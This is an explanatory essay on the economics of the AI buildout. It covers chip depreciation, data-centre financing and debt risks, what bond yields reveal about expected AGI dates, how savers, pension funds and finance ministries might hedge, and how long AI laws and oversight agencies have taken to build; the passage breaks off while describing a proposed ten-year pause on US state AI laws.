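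Most of the money spent on an AI data centre goes on computing equipment, which ages faster than the building or the power infrastructure. A typical 200-megawatt training campus uses about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts its cost at $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. Earlier investment booms put more of their money into long-lasting assets. Many railway investors lost their money, but the track they had paid for remained useful for decades. A failed AI boom would leave behind buildings and power connections, but also a large stock of ageing chips.

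### How long each part lasts

Estimates of a chip's useful life run from one year to nine. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment over six years, and that of data centres over seven to forty (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Amazon also used six years for its servers, but went back to five for some of them in early 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives a range of one to three years, partly because constant heavy use wears chips out. *On GPU Depreciation*, a blog post from the firm Ornn Compute, describes chips launched between 2014 and 2016 that a cloud provider kept in service for seven to nine years.

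Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the end of a chip's life. The analyst Brightman, whose work Fortune (2026) reported in April, counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly share of the purchase price and the cost of the capital tied up in it. By that test, AI hardware lasts about three years. Nvidia's H100, the industry's standard AI chip for several years, made $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. But the owner has already paid for the chip by then, and should keep it running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. A chip can therefore still be in use after eight years even if it stopped covering its full costs after three. The exception is a site that is short of power, where a newer chip would make better use of the electricity.

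Data centre buildings last longer than chips, though perhaps not as long as companies assume in their accounts. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of current AI chips can draw well over 100, so many older data centres would need expensive refits to house one. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a data centre can be running within two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Power stations vary more in build time and lifespan. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, US, took about ten years to build, and American regulators license reactors for forty years at first and often extend that by twenty.

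The slowest things to build also last the longest and are the easiest to put to another use if AI falls short of expectations. Chips take only months to make once a factory exists. A builder who is unsure of the date can start with the power connection and order the chips last, which leaves about two thirds of the cost of a campus uncommitted until near the end.

### A deadline for breaking even

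Suppose, with invented figures, that a server costs 100 and lasts five years. After running costs it earns 15 a year before AGI and 60 a year afterwards. If AGI arrives *t* years after the purchase, the server earns in total

15*t* + 60(5 − *t*) = 300 − 45*t*

This equals the purchase price when *t* is about 4.4. The owner loses money if AGI arrives later, and loses 25 if it does not arrive within the five years, because the server then brings in only 75. Discounting future income at 5% a year moves the break-even point from 4.4 to about 4.1 years.

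The deadline is very sensitive to how long the server lasts.

| Life of the server | Total earned if AGI does not arrive in that time | AGI must arrive within |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 45 | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 75 | 4.4 years |
| 6 years | 90 | 5.8 years |
| 7 years | 105 | no deadline |

If the server lasts seven years, it pays for itself without AGI, but if it lasts only three, it does so only if AGI arrives almost immediately. The accounting dispute about chip lifetimes can therefore matter as much to an investor as the dispute about AGI.

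Buying can make sense even for an investor who thinks early arrival is unlikely. With a constant hazard rate and a median of ten years, the five-year server loses money in nearly three cases out of four, but it earns about 110 on average because it earns so much in the other cases. The average falls to 100 at a median of about fourteen years and to 93 at twenty. In Ord's forecast from early 2026, transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving within five years. If that chance is spread evenly over the period, the purchase would very nearly break even on average.

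The same forecast is a worse bet for lenders. If the owner borrowed 80 of the 100, the lender will get back 80 plus interest however soon AGI comes, but will lose the interest and 5 of the loan if it doesn't come in time. Shareholders can reasonably accept a bet that usually fails if the wins are large enough, but lenders can't because they don't share in the wins.

Suppose a power plant also costs 100 but lasts thirty years. It earns 7 a year from ordinary customers, or 10 a year from data centres once AGI has arrived. If AGI never arrives, the plant earns 210 over its life, which is worth 108 today at a discount rate of 5% but only 79 at 8%. Interest rates therefore matter more to the owner than the date of AGI, provided the plant can sell to other customers. A plant built beside one remote campus, with no line to the public grid, is nearly as exposed to that date as the chips on the campus.

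### What companies are spending, and with whose money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion, and all the early guidance for 2027 is higher. Van Nieuwerburgh expected the 2026 total for these four companies and Oracle to exceed $800 billion, up from $97 billion in 2020, and to exceed the five companies' operating cash flow for the first time.

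When capital spending exceeds operating cash flow, the companies have to raise the difference elsewhere. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The company sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion of stock.

No single figure measures how much of the boom is funded by debt. The Bank of England expects the largest data-centre companies (hyperscalers) to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, equal to more than a third of their capital spending, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Bonds are only one way to borrow, however. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that includes more types of borrowing, in which debt would provide about 40% of the $2.9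 trillion needed between 2025 and 2028. Most of that debt would come from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Debt on individual buildings is much higher than this average, typically 70% to 80% of their value, because the technology companies put their own money mainly into the chips.

Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana to the investment firm Blue Owl, and in October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion towards a cost of about $30 billion. The bonds mature in 2049. Meta will be the only tenant, under five successive four-year leases from 2029, and may leave part or all of the site when each lease ends. If it leaves, the owners will sell the property, and Meta must pay the difference if it sells for less than a guaranteed minimum. For now, neither the future leases nor the guarantee is on Meta's balance sheet. The Bank of England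 estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion.

In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) describe a scenario in which weak investment and profits undermine optimistic expectations and AI-related assets fall in price. They are most worried about circular deals, in which one AI company invests in another that has promised to buy its products. In fourteen such deals since 2023, companies exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a company that received the money gets into trouble, its backers lose both an investment and a customer. Vamvakidis and Wu want limits on borrowing in the sector, and warn that governments have much less room than before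 to support their economies after a shock.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had already named late profits as a danger, along with overvalued returns and a loss of public trust, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Late profits are a timeline risk because people who borrowed on the assumption that AI would do everything its backers hope for by 2029 could be ruined even if it does so later. Neither the Bank nor the IMF predicts a crash, but the IMF's central forecast for the world economy assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

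A reversal might do less damage to the wider economy than these sums suggest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the boom's effects using the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment is now about 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), 1.3 percentage points above the earlier trend. The building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because about three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. The effect doubles to 0.6% when the accompanying rise in share prices is included, because it makes households richer and readier to spend. If the building and the share gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, a slowdown well short of a recession.

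Half of the effect therefore comes from share prices, which depend on expectations of AI and could fall within a week if people began to expect it to arrive later. The estimate of the damage from a bust is also less certain than the estimate of the gain from the boom. The Fed's model is roughly symmetric, so a bust looks like the boom in reverse, only faster. It barely accounts for the forced sales and linked defaults that the IMF and the Bank of England fear. Furman presents it as one of several models that a full answer would need.

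### Build more, expect less, or wait for the crash

The companies building data centres mostly think that building too little is riskier than building too much. In October, Amazon's managers told investors that this was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. They agreed that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient, but said the market was moving too fast for that. They expect their cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft cut its spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. If demand keeps exceeding supply, a company that holds back may lose customers for good, while one that builds too early can slow its next orders until demand catches up.

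In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter infer from the spending the beliefs that would justify it. They start by observing that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow as fast as their investment. In their model, the investment planned up to 2027 makes sense if a boom multiplies the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. They then consider a two-year window with a 50% chance each year of another jump of the same size. The spending indicates something about what the companies expect, as long as they are investing in their owners' interests, but it is not independent evidence that those expectations are right.

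Brightman thinks AI can succeed without rewarding its investors. Each company has to keep replacing its chips because its rivals do, and the spending protects its position "without creating value for shareholders", in a phrase Fortune quotes. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites research that found consumers gained a lot from online shopping, and AI could benefit its users in the same way. In the invented example, the owner kept 60 a year after AGI. If competition pushes that down to 25, the five-year server breaks even only if AGI arrives within two and a half years, and at 20, only if it arrives on the day of purchase. An investor who predicts the date correctly can therefore still lose money if others who also did so build data centres and the competition reduces what each owner keeps.

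Others expect the money to run out first. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in late 2025 that the large technology companies were overstating their profits by overestimating how long their chips last. Current use of AI gives the sceptics some support. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity was still small. Investors are also nervous. In one week of November, the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value, then recovered part of it.

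A crash would be weak evidence about whether AGI is coming. Suppose the owner of the five-year server has to renew a loan after three years, when AGI is still a year away. If the lender refuses, the owner has to sell the server cheaply, and the buyer collects the 60. Investors who borrow can therefore run out of time before their chips wear out. A crash could also delay AGI by cutting off the money for larger training runs, so investors who expect a crash should lengthen their timelines somewhat.

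Falling costs seem to support both the builders and Brightman. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year. If customers use twenty times as much when the price falls thirteenfold, the sellers' revenue rises by about half. If they use only five times as much, revenue falls by more than 60%. The builders are betting on the larger response. They can add that many customers move up to a better model when one appears, rather than staying with a fixed level of ability. Meta expects to make Muse, its personal agent, more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, and says this will make Muse profitable once its revenue has grown. But if Meta's rivals cut their costs just as fast, competition may force all of them to pass the savings on to customers.

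The source of the savings also matters, because better software lengthens an old chip's useful life by letting it do more work, while better chips shorten that life by making the old one uncompetitive. Princeton CITP estimated that one generation of Nvidia's chips ran trained models four to five times as fast as the last. Epoch AI's figure combines both kinds of improvement, so it doesn't show how long this year's chips will keep earning money.

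### Public money

Governments can reasonably make investments that a shareholder should refuse. A country's citizens still benefit if competition passes the gains from AI from shareholders to customers. A government also has to consider whether hospitals and universities could still run AI systems if a foreign supplier cut them off, which doesn't appear in a company's accounts. It still has to ask when each project will be ready and what it will be worth if AGI arrives earlier or later than expected.

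If AGI is likely within five years, the useful projects are those that add computing power at sites that already have electricity. A government can buy time on existing machines, put new chips into its own supercomputers, or speed up permits for projects that are nearly finished. A new chip factory will usually come too late. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, so a plant approved today would probably open around 2030. If AGI came first, the plant would still have value because demand for chips might be higher than ever, but it could not affect who had computing power when AGI arrived. Chip plants make more sense on medium and long timelines, and as insurance against a war over Taiwan on any timeline.

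Expanding the grid is closer to a no-regrets action, one worth taking whichever timeline proves right. Electric cars, heat pumps and factories can use the capacity if data centres do not. The main risk of wasting money is in building a line to a remote site that only a data centre would choose.

Large public computing centres, such as the European Union's planned AI gigafactories, are the hardest case because they combine long-lived buildings with short-lived chips. The European Commission proposed the gigafactories in February 2025 as public-private partnerships, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. On 13 November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe planned seven for about €30 billion, as the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. That is about a twentieth of what the four American companies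 plan to spend this year, and less than Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion for a single one-gigawatt campus. The gigafactories could give European researchers and companies computing power that no foreign firm can withdraw, but they will not put Europe ahead in a race to build AGI.

A centre approved in 2027 and built in two to three years would open around 2030. If AGI arrives in 2028, the centre will miss the years of fastest change, though it could still run AI systems for European users afterwards. If AGI arrives in 2035, the centre will be ready, but its first chips will be near the end of their lives or past it, and Europe would have to replace them. If the gigafactories divide their costs as American campuses do, computing equipment accounts for about €20 billion of the €30 billion. The EU and its partners should expect to pay roughly that much again every five or six years,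 so a long-term plan needs to budget for replacement equipment as well as construction.

Building in stages would reduce the possible loss. Suppose the partners first spend €10 billion on all the sites, buildings and power connections, and then €5 billion on a quarter of the chips. They release the last €15 billion only after a trigger agreed in advance, such as customers booking 80% of the first machines for six months. If demand never appears, they have spent half the money and still own the buildings and connections. If AGI comes in 2035, they can spend the rest on much better chips than they could have bought in 2030. The plan does worst if AGI arrives in 2030, when Europe would have a quarter of the planned capacity and might have to queue for the remaining chips. The partners could reduce that risk by paying chip makers to hold a place in the queue.

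A staged plan should count promises as well as payments. Germany promised Intel nearly €10 billion towards a chip plant in Magdeburg, but the money was to follow construction, so Germany had not paid it when Intel cancelled the project in 2025. Meta's right to leave Hyperion every four years gives it weaker protection, because it guaranteed the lenders a minimum value. Meta also pays for that right, since the project's debt costs at least one percentage point more than its own bonds would have, or more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, though part of that pays for keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet. If European governments guaranteed the loans of a gigafactory's private partners, they would take on the same kind of obligation and could owe most of the money even if they had cancelled the later stages.

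## What interest rates reveal about expected dates

The cost to a government of building a computing centre, or of guaranteeing someone else's loan for one, depends on interest rates, which should depend partly on when people expect AGI. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond prices are therefore evidence about timelines. People who expect AI to make them far richer within ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend now, and those who expect it to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases fewer people want to lend and borrowers have to offer more, so interest rates should rise years before AGI arrives.

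The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with prices, and the yield on these bonds (the yearly return if held to the end) measures this rate fairly directly. At the end of 2022, the 30-year real yield in the United States was only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next thirty to fifty years or the bond market was badly wrong.

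### A rule for interest rates

The argument rests on a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The rate at which people discount the future, *δ*, includes their chance of not living to see it. The parameter *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Economists often assume "log utility", which makes *γ* equal to 1, so that someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. Then, if *δ* is 1% and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If growth were 30%, a common benchmark for explosive growth driven by AI, the rate would be 31%.

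Suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years and then jumps to 30%. If everyone is certain of this, a 30-year bond yields nearly 22%. If they think the jump has a 50% chance, and that growth will otherwise stay at 2%, the bond yields about 5.3%. At a 10% chance it yields only about 3.35%, barely more than if everyone expected growth to stay at 2%.

The yield rises so little because a bond's price is an average over possible futures. With log utility, a bond that pays one dollar in *T* years is worth

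*P* = e<sup>−*δT*</sup> × E[*C*<sub>0</sub> / *C*<sub>*T*</sub>]

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is consumption today, *C*<sub>*T*</sub> is consumption when the bond pays out, and E is the average over outcomes, weighted by probability. The yield is −ln(*P*)/*T*. Without the jump, the 30-year bond is worth 41 cents today. With a certain jump, people will be consuming almost 500 times as much by then, an extra dollar will mean almost nothing to them, and the bond is worth less than a fifth of a cent. A 10% chance of the jump therefore takes about 10% off the price. Spread over thirty years, that is a third of a percentage point a year. A 10% chance of extinction within the thirty years would have the same effect, because nobody would be there to collect.

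The 30-year yield is also a poor guide to the date. The bond would lose nearly all its value whether the jump came in year 2 or year 10, so its yield hardly differs between the two cases. Estimating the date requires comparing bonds of different maturities.

| Chance of the jump | 10-year yield, jump in year 2 | 30-year yield, jump in year 2 | 10-year yield, jump in year 10 | 30-year yield, jump in year 10 |
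|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 8.9% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 3.0% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 25.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 21.7% |

### Yields in late 2026

Real yields have risen a good deal since Chow and colleagues first wrote. The American 10-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% by 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year real yield was 2.75% on 31 March. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called this the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought traders would push rates up unmistakably if they expected growth of 10% or more, but that an expectation of 5% would be hard to detect.

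If AGI had caused the whole rise in the 30-year real yield up to March, the chance of the jump in the illustration would have risen from zero to about 29%. Halperin attributes the rise since the pandemic mostly to central banks' fight against inflation, so AGI's share is probably much smaller. The gap between yields on shorter and longer bonds also gives little sign of an early boom. In early December, the ordinary 10-year yield, which includes expected inflation, was only 0.21 percentage points above the two-year yield. In the illustration, even a 10% chance of a jump in year 2 would produce a gap of 0.9 points.

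METR's November report on faster AI research offered a natural test of whether bond yields respond to AGI forecasts. Figures in Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) imply that the ordinary 30-year yield rose from about 5.31% at the end of October to 5.48% on 13 November, then fell to 5.295% by 23 November. In those weeks, forecasters brought their expected AGI dates forward by years. Bond traders either did not change their expected dates or did not think the dates mattered for bonds.

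### Do rates follow expected growth?

The Ramsey rule is useful for this purpose only if real rates respond to expected growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. They compared ten-year growth forecasts with ten-year real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds where available and adjusting for the risk of government default. Rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth, and they usually rose when forecasts rose. A one-percentage-point rise in expected growth went with a rise in rates of 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about half a point.

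Expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in real rates, though, depending on the measure. An average response of half a point also suggests that *γ* is nearer to 0.5 than to 1, which would lower the rate at 30% growth from 31% to 16%. That would still be extraordinary, but it is extrapolated far beyond the data, in which no country expected growth anywhere near 30%. The evidence on extinction is more indirect, because nobody has measured how interest rates respond to a danger that threatens everyone. But people in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

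A more direct test is to measure how bond yields change around news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; extended July 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It measured how US government bond yields changed from six weeks before each release to six weeks after, and compared the results with those for thousands of sets of random dates from the same years.

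Bond yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some maturities. The fall began up to three weeks before the release and lasted at least six weeks after it. In the window from three weeks before the release to three weeks after, a result this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. The figure for the full window was 13%, so the evidence for a lasting fall is weaker.

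Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how Metaculus's median forecast date for AGI moved around the time of each one. The date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, and in the narrower window a fall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Good news about AI progress therefore seems to lower long-term interest rates, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies.

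Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release led investors to expect 0.049 percentage points less consumption growth a year, or a 0.098-point lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Over thirty releases, the first figure adds up to almost 1.5 points, most of the normal growth in rich countries. It is hard to believe that investors watched AI improve for three years and concluded that the economy would nearly stop growing. Andrews and Farboodi also find these magnitudes surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

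Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate, which is the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They found that the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around AI releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and news from Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it.

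The two studies are not independent, because Christensen and Rudebusch took their AI dates from the earlier work. Both could also miss beliefs that change slowly, as people use the models at work or read about them months later. But together they rule out fairly well the explanation that real rates rose because expected growth jumped each time a better model appeared.

### How AGI could be near and yields still low

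The simplest explanation is that most traders do not expect AGI soon, or expect it to change the economy slowly. Interest rates depend on how much people will consume, not on what the best AI system can do. If AGI arrives in 2028 but firms take fifteen years to adopt it, growth may rise by one or two percentage points at first, and the 10-year yield will barely change. Even a trader who accepts Ord's one in five chance of transformative AI within five years need not demand a very high yield. In the illustration, that belief would add about 1.6 percentage points to the 10-year yield if growth jumped to 30% in year 5, and about 0.7 points if it jumped to 10%.

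Traders who expect explosive growth might also find it hard to profit from being right. They could borrow long-term bonds, sell them and buy them back after the price fell. If everyone else came to believe the jump had a 50% chance of happening, the price of the 30-year bond would halve. But the trade is worthwhile only if others change their minds while money still matters. If they do so only after growth has exploded, the traders would already have plenty and the profit would add little. If AI kills everyone, they would collect nothing. In the meantime, a one-percentage-point fall in yields would raise the bond's price by 35%, and the loss might force them to close the trade.

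Chow and colleagues answer that, if the market is wrong, investors could make at least a trillion dollars from American government bonds alone. They add that people could also benefit by borrowing cheaply and spending the money now. This doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind, but few people can borrow for thirty years at close to the government's rate.

Who gets richer may matter more. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a model by New York University economist Caleb Maresca in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In models of this kind, the gains go mainly to people who own shares and other risky assets. Everyone else faces lower or less certain wages and buys safe bonds as a precaution, which pushes yields down despite the rapid growth.

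Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2023. They argued that rich investors have more influence on prices, so rates would rise even if only a small elite became very wealthy, because its members would want to spend early. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The first reply is weaker if the elite hold their wealth in shares and leave the bond market to people worried about their jobs. Björkegren's follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), gives some support to the idea that investors expect the gains to be concentrated. Yields fell around releases of models that companies kept to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone could download and run. One would expect this pattern if investors thought downloadable models would spread the gains more widely, though other explanations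 are possible.

Risk can also keep a belief in fast growth from showing up fully in interest rates. In the model that Wachter and Wachter fitted to technology companies' investment, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year. Under the Ramsey rule with *γ* equal to 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 7% would raise interest rates by five percentage points. The model's safe rate rises by only about half a point, because the outcome is so uncertain that people want the safety of bonds.

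Another explanation is that faster growth would help the United States pay its debts, so good news about AI makes its bonds safer and lowers their yields. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose this in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

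Finally, ordinary forces move real rates by as much as a moderate chance of AGI would. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) estimates that the natural rate in advanced economies fell by about five points over half a century, mainly because the supply of savings grew. Public debt and borrowing to build data centres now push it up. Policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while Kevin Warsh, its chair, argues that AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. In the illustration, someone who set the normal 30-year rate one point too low would infer a 26% chance of the jump when the true chance was zero.

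Bond yields are therefore useful evidence against the claim that investors widely and confidently expect explosive growth that benefits most people within about ten years. They are much weaker evidence on whether investors see a one in five chance of such growth, or expect AGI to spread slowly or enrich only a few people.

### Savers, pension funds and finance ministries

An office worker who owns little and may lose their salary to AGI has reason to save more, although the Ramsey rule, read literally, implies that anyone who expects AGI within five years should save less. The worker also has reason to hold shares, because AGI may raise share prices while lowering wages. The case for doing both is strongest for the young, who have decades of earnings at risk. A 63-year-old has few working years left to insure and, if AGI takes until 2045, may have to sell shares after a crash and miss the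 recovery.

A fund that holds shares across the whole market is a better form of this insurance than shares in a handful of AI companies. Chow and colleagues point out that the winning company may not be listed on a stock exchange, that a government may take over the company or its profits, and that higher interest rates would reduce what future profits are worth today. If AGI is far off, the case for extra AI shares mostly disappears, and an inflation-linked bond yielding 2.91% looks quite attractive, since it turns 100 into 133 in today's money over ten years.

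The choice between short and long bonds is harder, even for someone sure of an early date. If yields rise by one point, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses 26% of its value, while a two-year bond loses only 2%. Short bonds are safer if Chow and colleagues are right that rates will rise. But if investors keep responding to AI progress as they did from 2022 to 2025, long bonds will gain. PIMCO, a bond manager that benefits when investors buy bonds, thinks AI may favour bonds over the medium term.

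This uncertainty is a reason for pension funds not to bet on interest rates. Suppose a fund owes pensions worth 100 today, all due in thirty years, and holds 100 in two-year bonds because its trustees expect AGI to raise rates. If yields rise by one point, the value of its debts falls to 74 and that of its assets to 98, leaving a surplus of 24. If yields fall by one point, its debts grow to 135 and its assets only to 102, leaving a shortfall of 33. With 30-year bonds, its assets and debts would have moved together. Matching the maturity of bonds to the dates when pensions are due makes sense on every AGI timeline, and trustees who want to prepare for an early date can do so with the part of a fund already invested in shares.

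A finance ministry is on the other side of the trade, because it gains if rates rise after it has borrowed long-term at a low rate. Take a country whose debt equals one year's GDP and whose budget balances apart from interest. If growth jumps to 30% and the debt carries a fixed real rate of 3%, the debt falls to 26% of GDP within five years. If the ministry has to refinance the whole debt every year at 31%, the debt rises to 105% of GDP.

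The ministry is most at risk before the boom, when investors may already demand higher rates but the extra tax revenue has not arrived. If the real rate rose from 3% to 5.3% and a fifth of the debt came due each year, interest would cost an extra 0.5% of GDP in the first year and 2.3% by the fifth. Borrowing for longer terms delays most of that cost. At early December's yields, the United States would pay only 0.21 percentage points a year more to borrow for ten years than for two. That is a small price for protection in case AGI arrives early, and little would be wasted if it arrives late.

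A government that borrows more, rather than for longer, is betting that AGI will arrive early. If AGI does not arrive for twenty years, and real interest rates stay at 3% and growth at 2%, a debt of 100% of GDP grows to 122% of GDP even if the government balances the rest of its budget. A government that had also cut taxes because it expected AI to make up the revenue would owe even more. Early AGI might not solve the problem either, because a country that relies on taxing wages could see its revenue fall while its economy boomed.

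## Laws, regulators and safety nets that take years to build

A finance ministry that begins to expect AGI sooner can change its borrowing within weeks. But a new tax to replace lost revenue from wages requires a bill, a vote, trained staff and a working computer system. Recent AI laws give a fair idea of how long this takes. The quickest took less than two years and the slowest more than five.

### How long recent laws and agencies have taken

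When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, it included no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Legislators added such rules during negotiations, which went on for a year after ChatGPT appeared. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the duties on makers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

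That makes five years and three months from proposal to enforcement. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT before proposing a law, it would have gained these powers in early 2028 at the same pace. Starting early helped even though the first draft was aimed at other kinds of AI, because legislators could add the missing rules to a bill already in progress.

American states have moved faster. New York's RAISE Act began as a bill in March 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months later. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The governor signed the Act only after negotiating a weaker version, which cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The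 law firm Morrison Foerster noted that it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits do not start until 2028.

Staffing an agency can take longer than passing a law. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office oversees the US military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026 it had filled three of the ten posts that a 2023 memo authorised for this work, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), a news report on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. At that rate, about one post a year, the office would be fully staffed in 2033. It may take longer, because officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

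Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the same audit, adds that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete. The audit ran for two years. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* also reports that the department restructured repeatedly. It abolished the office's predecessor in 2022, and in August 2025 it moved the office one level down, so its head no longer reports to the deputy secretary of defence.

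| Measure | Time taken | AGI in mid-2027 | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months from proposal | Ready, with under a year's practice | Ready | In force, but probably needs rewriting |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months from bill | Ready, with six months' practice | Ready | In force, but probably needs rewriting |
| Illinois audits | About 18 months from signature | Too late | Ready, after two years of audits | In force, but probably needs rewriting |
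| Pentagon oversight posts | 3 of 10 filled after about three years | Understaffed | Understaffed at the present pace | Staffed, if the office survives |

A law can take effect in time and still fail to cover the danger. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If a company automated its own research in 2027 and kept the model for internal use, a power to restrict sales would do little. New York will learn of dangerous incidents sooner than it otherwise would, which is useful, but receiving a report does not by itself allow the state to stop a release.

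A country that expects AGI to arrive late can't assume that an agency it builds now will last until then. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons-testing office cut from 126 civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By the following February, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active projects in one of the department's fast-track programmes. An agency can lose years of accumulated expertise in a week, so preparing for late AGI means paying to maintain agencies as well as to create them.

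### Ten years without state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz, argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and help China catch up. They said Congress could use the time to write a single national law.

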